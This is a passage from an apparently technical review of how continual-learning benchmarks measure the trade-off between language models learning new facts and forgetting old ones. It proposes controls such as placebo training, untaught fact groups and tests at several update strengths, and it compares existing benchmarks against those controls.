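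The frozen model got about 40% of the changed facts right, but Choi doesn't report its score on the unchanged ones. Higher ranks clearly retained less than rank 8, but without that score it isn't clear whether rank 8 caused any forgetting. The lower ranks caused none if the frozen model scored 74% on the unchanged facts, but even rank 8 lost 11 points if it scored 85%.

Which of the two methods learns better depends on the rank used. On the 24-month average for taught facts, the periodic scheme beats replay at rank 8 but loses at every higher rank. With reworded questions, it still wins at rank 16 but loses from rank 32 upward. Someone who tested only the usual rank would have chosen the wrong method for learning.

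The ranking also depends on the month of testing. The scheme got 97.3% of the taught facts right just after each six-monthly retraining, but averaged 86.8% between retrainings. Month 24 was a retraining month, so testing only at the end measured the scheme at its best. At rank 8, it led replay by 13.1 points in that month, compared with 4.0 on average. At ranks 16 and 32, it led in month 24 even though replay was ahead on average. At ranks 64 and 72, it nearly tied with replay in month 24 but trailed by nine points on average. The average lead changed a great deal with rank, but the bias from testing only at the end stayed between 8 and 9.5 points.

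A final test can also hide differences between versions of the same method. Choi tried retraining every three, six and twelve months. All three versions scored about 96.9% at the end, because all three schedules called for retraining in month 24, the last month. Over the whole period, they averaged 94.3%, 88.5% and 81.3% respectively.

WISE, a method for editing individual facts, shows an even larger gap between early and late testing. It answered every question correctly just after each of 200 edits. When Choi tested all the facts together at the end, it got 39% right, about the same as the frozen model. When all the edits were about sports teams, it got 33% right and gave the same answer 80% of the time. This test used only one software version of WISE, so the method may do better in others.

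The periodic scheme's real advantage is that it takes less computing time. Over 24 months, it retrains on 6, 12, 18 and 24 months of changes and trains its small adapter once on each month, for a total of 84 months' worth of training data. Monthly replay uses 1 + 2 + … + 24, or 300 months' worth, which is 3.6 times as much. The measured saving in computing time was 3.5-fold.

The data are also narrow, since most of the changes concern which sports team a person plays for. The benchmark doesn't fully track repeated changes to the same fact, so if a player moves twice, a model could get credit for remembering the second of the three teams.

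Choi suggests declaring one method the winner only if it stays ahead at every time, rank and wording chosen in advance. This standard is demanding and applies only to the range tested, but it would have prevented all the misleading results above. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* also argues for judging systems over time.

A method's score also depends on when during an update it is measured. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, found that models often learned facts during a narrow part of training and then did not retain them. Performance outside the training material declined from early epochs. They recommend deciding when to stop training by testing what the model has learned, because a falling training loss doesn't show this. Comparing methods at one fixed epoch could measure one near its peak and another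 well past it.

### Comparing retention at equal learning

Comparing frontiers, with each method run at several strengths, makes it unnecessary to decide first how much a new fact is worth.

In Choi's results, the periodic scheme got 88.5% of taught facts and 64.6% of unchanged facts right. Replay would match the scheme on taught facts somewhere between rank 8 and rank 16, where it got about 74% of unchanged facts right. The scheme therefore retained less at equal learning, even though it ranked above rank-8 replay on taught facts alone. However, this compares replay at several ranks with the periodic scheme at only one setting. Another setting might do better, and Choi gives no retention scores for the versions that retrain every three or twelve months.

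CKL's learning-rate experiment allows a similar comparison. A straight line between K-Adapter's two settings suggests that it would retain about 17.1% after learning 18.8%, the most that plain training learned. Plain training retained 11.2% at that level. At K-Adapter's lower setting, where it learned 14.9%, its lead was only about two points (19.9% against 17.7%), which may be noise. The advantage at the high end is probably real, but FUAR doesn't show that the advantage grows with learning, because it averages over the whole update.

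Without a frontier, readers can easily mistake a weaker update for a better method. In the InstructReplay experiments, LoRA forgot half as much as plain fine-tuning but also learned only a third as much. LoRA scores better when forgetting is subtracted from learning (A − F), but worse when forgetting is divided by learning (F/A is 2.7 for LoRA against 1.8). Neither calculation shows how much LoRA would forget if it learned as much as plain fine-tuning did. To find out, Shi and colleagues would need to train it longer, or at a higher rank or learning rate.

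The comparison of different penalties is more informative because learning was almost the same throughout, between 14.0 and 15.6 points, so the differences in forgetting can't come from learning less. The models lost 20.6 points on the general tests when the penalty applied to the new factual answers, 9.2 when it applied to text that the original model had generated without a prompt, and 2.4 when it applied to answers to general instructions.

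Strengthening the penalty eventually did cause a trade-off. On Qwen3, a weight of 0.25 cut forgetting from 20.3 points to 1.4. A weight of 4 cut it slightly further but also reduced learning by a quarter. Shi and colleagues chose 0.25 because it gave the highest combined score on two of their six settings, so the other four are a fairer test.

### Moving along the curve or shifting it

There are theoretical reasons to expect some methods to shift the frontier and others only to move the model along it. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* analyses a simplified transformer with one layer, in which training on facts pushes each token's predictions towards the frequencies of the answers in the training text. If a share α of that text is new and the rest is replayed, the predictions for a token move towards:

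(1 − α) × frequencies of the old answers + α × frequencies of the new answers

With no replay, α is 1 and the old answers eventually disappear. Any replay keeps some weight on the old answers, so it changes the model that training eventually produces.

Regularisation instead adds a penalty such as (k/2) Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ* is a weight's old value, ωᵢ is its importance to the old knowledge and k sets the overall strength. According to *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, this slows forgetting but doesn't change the end point, because some weights have too little importance for the penalty to hold them in place. In tests with invented biographies, such a penalty delayed forgetting but had not reduced it by the end of training.

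If that is right, a penalty can seem to protect old knowledge when researchers compare methods after the same number of steps, because the penalised model has learned less. Comparing methods at equal learning should remove much of this advantage, but replay should keep its own. However, the result depends on the simplified model and on some weights mattering more than others, so a strong penalty on every weight could still change the end point.

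CKL doesn't test this prediction well, because RecAdam's penalty and Mix-review's share of old text both shrink during training. By the end, both methods are close to plain training, which may be why T5 retained about the same amount with all three. The poor result for Mix-review is therefore weak evidence against replay. Replay with a constant share of old text would be a better test.

The biography experiments also show how to compare methods above a minimum level of learning. For the smallest model, Pythia-160M, the paper looks for the best retention only among runs that scored above 90% on new people by one measure of first-token accuracy. It tests two ways of generating replay text, LAMOL and its own method, STOC, which prompts the original model with the parts of the new text that receive most attention. With ordinary full training and half the text replayed, models trained with either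 method got about 94% of first tokens right for new people, by a closely related measure. For people from the original training, accuracy was 21.0% with LAMOL and 55.9% with STOC.

By exact match, however, the two runs had not learned equally. LAMOL got 85.3% of the new answers and 6.0% of the old ones exactly right, while STOC got 71.4% and 29.8%. This stricter scoring suggests a possible trade-off rather than better retention at equal learning. With only a tenth of the text replayed, STOC's learning rose to 77.4% and its retention fell to 7.2%. It still retained more than LAMOL but learned slightly less than LAMOL's 79.8%. First-token accuracy was too close to its ceiling to show these differences.

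The learning score used for matching therefore needs to be far enough below its maximum that it can still rise, and it should measure the kind of answer users need. As with the choice of epoch in LAMA-CKL, researchers should choose the settings for each frontier on a separate set of facts. This matters most when one method has been tuned far more than another.

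## Putting the controls together in one benchmark

To show a trade-off, a benchmark has to separate the effects of learning particular facts from the effects that any training would have on the model. No existing benchmark fully does this, although most of the necessary controls appear in at least one of them. A benchmark that combined these controls would need four groups of facts and three kinds of run. The study that comes closest to this found that most of the forgetting it measured came from learning new facts.

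### Four groups of facts and three kinds of run

| Group | Did the model know it? | Is it in the training text? | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, taught | No | Yes | Learning plus general drift |
| B, held out | Yes | No | Retention without rehearsal |
| C, untaught | No | No | General drift, such as better guessing |
| D, rehearsed | Yes | Yes | Retention with rehearsal |

All four groups use the same relations in the same proportions. For example, if the relation is "head of government", the taught and untaught facts are both about countries that have recently changed their leader, but the training text only includes articles about the taught facts. The held-out and rehearsed facts are about countries whose leader has not changed.

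The three kinds of run are the frozen model, placebo training, and real updates at several strengths. A researcher could proceed like this:

1. Choose relations with one right answer per subject, and changes that happened after the model's training cutoff. Otherwise the test rejects correct answers or counts old facts as new. (One of TempWiki's printed examples asks for São Paulo's twin city and accepts only Buenos Aires.)
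2. Ask the frozen model each question many times with different prompts, and keep only the facts it always or never gets right. This removes most lucky guesses and borderline cases.
3. Randomly divide the unknown facts between A and C, and the known facts between B and D. The training text is then the only systematic difference within each pair.
4. Collect several differently worded passages for each fact in A and D, then remove any passage that states a fact in B or C. Otherwise the held-out facts get rehearsed and the untaught ones get taught.
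5. Make the placebo text by replacing the passages about A with equally long passages about other facts the model already knows. This gives the model the same amount of training and practice without the new facts.
6. Train one copy of the model on each text with the same settings and number of steps, and repeat this at three or more strengths per method. A single strength gives only one point on the frontier.
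7. Test all four groups at several points during training, using wordings that appeared in neither the selection nor the training. Retention can fall and recover within a single run.
8. For a series of updates, keep B the same throughout and teach part of C in a later update. The fixed set shows how losses add up, and the later facts already have a starting score.

An experiment by Palit and colleagues shows why step 7 matters. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies, then taught it new ones at different learning rates and batch sizes. Recall of the old facts took up to three times as many steps to reach its lowest point in some settings as in others, but the share of new facts learned by that point was nearly the same across settings. Testing two methods after the same number of steps could therefore measure one when its recall of old facts is lowest and the other after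 recall has recovered.

The placebo in step 5 will usually change the weights less than the real update does, because the model makes smaller errors on facts it already knows. The difference between the two runs therefore reflects both the new facts and the larger weight changes. A second placebo, with new facts from unrelated relations, would show whether learning any new facts causes the same forgetting.

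### A worked example

The percentages of correct answers in this table are invented.

| Group | Frozen model | Placebo training | Real update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, taught | 2 | 5 | 46 |
| B, held out | 95 | 90 | 83 |
| C, untaught | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| D, rehearsed | 95 | 96 | 96 |

The score on the taught facts rises by 44 points, but the score on the untaught facts also rises by 6, although the text doesn't contain them. Learning therefore accounts for 38 of the 44 points. Half of the 6-point rise also appears under placebo training, so practice with the format could explain it. The other half probably comes from something the taught passages have in common, such as the names currently in the news.

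The score on the held-out facts falls by 12 points in the real update and by 5 under placebo training. So 7 points of the loss come from learning the new facts, and the other 5 would have been lost without them. The score on the rehearsed facts rises by 1 point, which shows that the model can learn this much and still answer questions about old facts if the training text repeats them.

A benchmark with only the taught and held-out groups would have shown 44 points learned and 12 lost. The corrected figures are 38 points learned and 7 lost.

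These figures come from one strength of the method, so they don't show a trade-off yet. Suppose that at a weaker setting the model scores 30% on the taught facts, 6% on the untaught ones and 89% on the held-out ones, and that a placebo at the same setting leaves it at 92% on the held-out facts. Learning is then 24 points, and the loss due to learning is 3. The stronger setting adds 14 points of learning and increases the loss due to learning by 4 points, which is a trade-off. If that loss had stayed at 3 points, the extra forgetting at the stronger setting would have come from harder training in general.

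The example also shows how much of the loss an overlap with the training text can hide. If a retention set accidentally contained 8% rehearsed facts and 92% held-out ones, its score after the real update would be 0.08 × 96 + 0.92 × 83, or 84%, instead of 83%. With 24% rehearsed facts, it would be 86%. The overlap would have to reach 46% to hide half of the 12-point loss. An overlap of the size found in TemporalWiki therefore hides little of the loss when the score is accuracy.

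### How many facts the test needs

Two methods tested on the same facts will agree on most of them, so only the facts on which they differ help to show which is better. If p is the share of facts on which they differ and d is the difference between their scores, the usual approximation for the number of facts needed is:

n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. To detect a 3-point difference in retention when the methods differ on 10% of facts, the test would need (0.620 + 0.265)² / 0.0009, or about 870 facts. Only the better method would be right on about 57 of them, and only the other method on about 30. If the methods differed on 20% of facts, the test would need about 1,740.

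Using the same questions for both methods saves a lot of work. With separate questions, the test would need about 2,300 facts for each method to distinguish scores of 83% and 86%.

By the same formula, the smallest detectable difference with LAMA-CKL's 500 retention facts is about 4 points. If two methods differed on five of TempWiki's 50 stable facts (10%), and the same method was right on all five, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is still above the usual 5% threshold.

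The figure of 870 is a minimum, because facts with the same relation or answer may be lost together and so provide less information than independent ones. It also accounts only for variation from the choice of facts. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change the score too, and adding questions won't reduce that variation. EvolvingQA has plenty of retention questions, but Kim and colleagues report results from a single run. Choi's study repeated its main comparisons three times, and accuracy on unchanged facts had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.5 points between runs. Comparing two methods' losses after subtracting a placebo for each would need even more facts, because the placebo scores also contain error.

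### What studies with such controls found

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues used three of the four groups. They asked the model each question about Wikipedia facts 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model consistently got it right and unknown if it never got it right. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and held out other known facts from the same relations.

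They also trained the model on the known facts alone, as a placebo. In two more runs, they used both kinds of fact but trained only the feed-forward layers in one and only the attention layers, which move information between words, in the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights.

| Run | Taught (A) | Rehearsed (D) | Held out (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
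| Known facts only (placebo) | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |
| Both kinds, all weights | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Both kinds, feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Both kinds, attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |

The held-out score was 17.8 points lower when the training included unknown facts. A difference in the number of training steps probably doesn't explain the gap. The placebo set had only half as many questions, so the same number of epochs would mean half as many steps, but the placebo score stayed stable throughout training. The attention-only run supports the same conclusion, because it used the full set of questions, learned almost none of the unknown facts and lost little of its held-out score. However, it also had fewer weights to change.

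Kaplan and colleagues included no untaught facts, so they couldn't subtract general drift from learning. The attention-only run is a rough substitute. That model learned to answer in the right format but got only 1% of the unknown facts right, so format and guessing probably contributed little to the 94.6%.

Their placebo run also helps to judge a remedy for forgetting. They added a penalty for departing from the predictions of a copy of the model that had trained on the known facts for one epoch. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts, and its held-out score fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 without it. The drop was about the same as in the placebo run, so the penalty removed almost all the forgetting caused by new facts.

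A second experiment shows that using the frozen model as the only baseline can be misleading. After ordinary training on 15,000 general instructions, the model's accuracy on held-out facts was 2.6 points below its starting score, but 7.4 points below the highest score reached in any of the runs. Early training had improved its answers to old questions, which hid most of the later loss. With the penalty, the model finished 3.1 points above its starting score, which could be mistaken for improved retention, but 1.7 points below the peak. Because a peak score is partly due to chance, a placebo tested at the same time would be a better baseline.

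How much a model forgets also depends on which new facts it learns. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries various invented places are in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned all of them, even when there were a million. Learning places with random identifiers never lowered its score on held-out facts by more than 4 points, while learning a million with realistic names lowered it by 39. With 10,000 places, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

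If new facts mainly damage facts about similar subjects, a retention set built from other relations could miss much of the damage. This is a good reason to match the groups by relation. It's also a reason to avoid using random strings as the facts to learn, since they may make an update look safer than it is.

The timing of the loss differs between studies. In this study, held-out accuracy fell as the model learned the unknown facts. When Palit and colleagues taught OLMo 2 about invented people, recall of old facts collapsed before the model could recall almost any new ones. This may be because the new answers came from a separate pool. In their biography experiments, a shared pool produced only a slow decline. Matching by relation usually gives the groups a shared pool of answers, so such a benchmark would mostly show the slow decline. Some held-out facts should therefore have answers that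 don't occur in the training text.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) provides an even stricter control, although it tests copied documents rather than facts. It compares an OLMo 2 training run that included extra copies of certain documents with a control run, testing both every 1,000 updates. Before a copy appeared, the two models predicted the document almost equally well, differing by at most 0.0011 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log probability). The paper calls this an unplanned placebo.

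The copy then gave the first model a clear advantage, which faded. After 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 68% of the peak effect remained, and after 12,000 to 16,000, only 19% remained. Both models saw the same data after the copy, so the advantage didn't fade simply because the control was catching up.

A single test at the end of training would have missed this forgetting, because early and late copies had about the same effect by then. The early copies kept only 21% of their peak effect, compared with 82% for the latest, so their peak must have been much higher. Testing each group repeatedly reveals losses that a single comparison of old and new facts at the end may miss.

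### Signs of a missing control

Readers can often spot a missing control from the published results:

- Both scores change by about the same factor. This suggests a general effect that a placebo would have measured, as when perplexity roughly tripled on both of TemporalWiki's sets in the experiment by Atreya and colleagues.
- Retention improves without any replay. The model may have learned the question format, or the training text may repeat the old facts.
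- The frozen model does as well on the "new" facts as on the old ones. The new facts may have been in its original training text, or the test may be easy to guess.
- The results don't include the frozen model. Readers can then rank the methods but can't tell whether any of them learned or forgot anything, as in the TemporalWiki table by Seo and colleagues.
- Retention starts at exactly 100%. The researchers probably selected the facts with the same questions they used for the test, so some of the later loss may be regression to the mean.
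- Most methods fail to raise the learning score. The training may not include the tested facts, or it may be too weak. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, ordinary fine-tuning made only about 16 weight updates per interval, at a learning rate of 0.000001.
- A method that leaves the weights unchanged improves retention. The added material probably contains some answers or reveals the format, as may have happened with the retrieval system that Thede and colleagues tested.
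- Retention falls before the model has learned anything new. The cause is then probably a shift that affects many facts at once, and a later test may show recovery.

None of these signs proves that a result is wrong, since real transfer between facts could also raise both scores.

### Which controls the benchmarks have

The table covers the eight benchmarks as their creators used them. "Part" means a benchmark meets a condition only for some facts, methods or experiments. A question mark means the paper doesn't give the information, and a dash means the condition doesn't apply.

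| Control | CKL | TemporalWiki | LAMA-CKL | EvolvingQA | TiC-LM | WikiBigEdit | TempWiki | Choi's stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model tested on both sets | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | part |
| Facts sorted by what the model knew | part | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Similar relations in both sets | no | part | no | no | – | yes | no | ? |
| Retention facts kept out of the training text | no | no | part | part | part | no | part | yes |
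| Untaught new facts | no | part | no | no | part | no | part | no |
| Placebo training | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Several strengths | part | no | part | no | yes | part | no | yes |
| More than one wording per fact | no | no | part | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Repeated updates | part | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| At least 870 retention facts | yes | yes | no | yes | – | yes | no | ? |

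TiC-LM mainly compares its models with one trained from scratch on data from every month, rather than with the frozen model. CKL's annotators checked the facts to be learned against T5's original training text, but nobody checked whether T5 knew the facts to be retained. LAMA-CKL tests the model after every epoch, which varies the number of training steps but not the learning rate or adapter size. For untaught facts, an entry of "part" means that researchers tested a model on facts or text from later periods before training it on them. Those scores could serve as a control, but the facts or text come from different months and may differ in difficulty.

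No benchmark fully implements more than five of the ten controls. None of them includes placebo training, even though it needs no new test questions and only one more run per setting.

Most of the gaps would be fairly easy to close. LAMA-CKL needs a larger retention set and a second wording, and the unused facts that its models missed could form the untaught group. WikiBigEdit could take its retention questions only from unchanged facts, which its program already identifies. Choi's stream probably needs the least work. It would mainly need the frozen model's score on its unchanged facts, a group of untaught changes from the same months, and an adapter trained for just as long on facts the model already knows.
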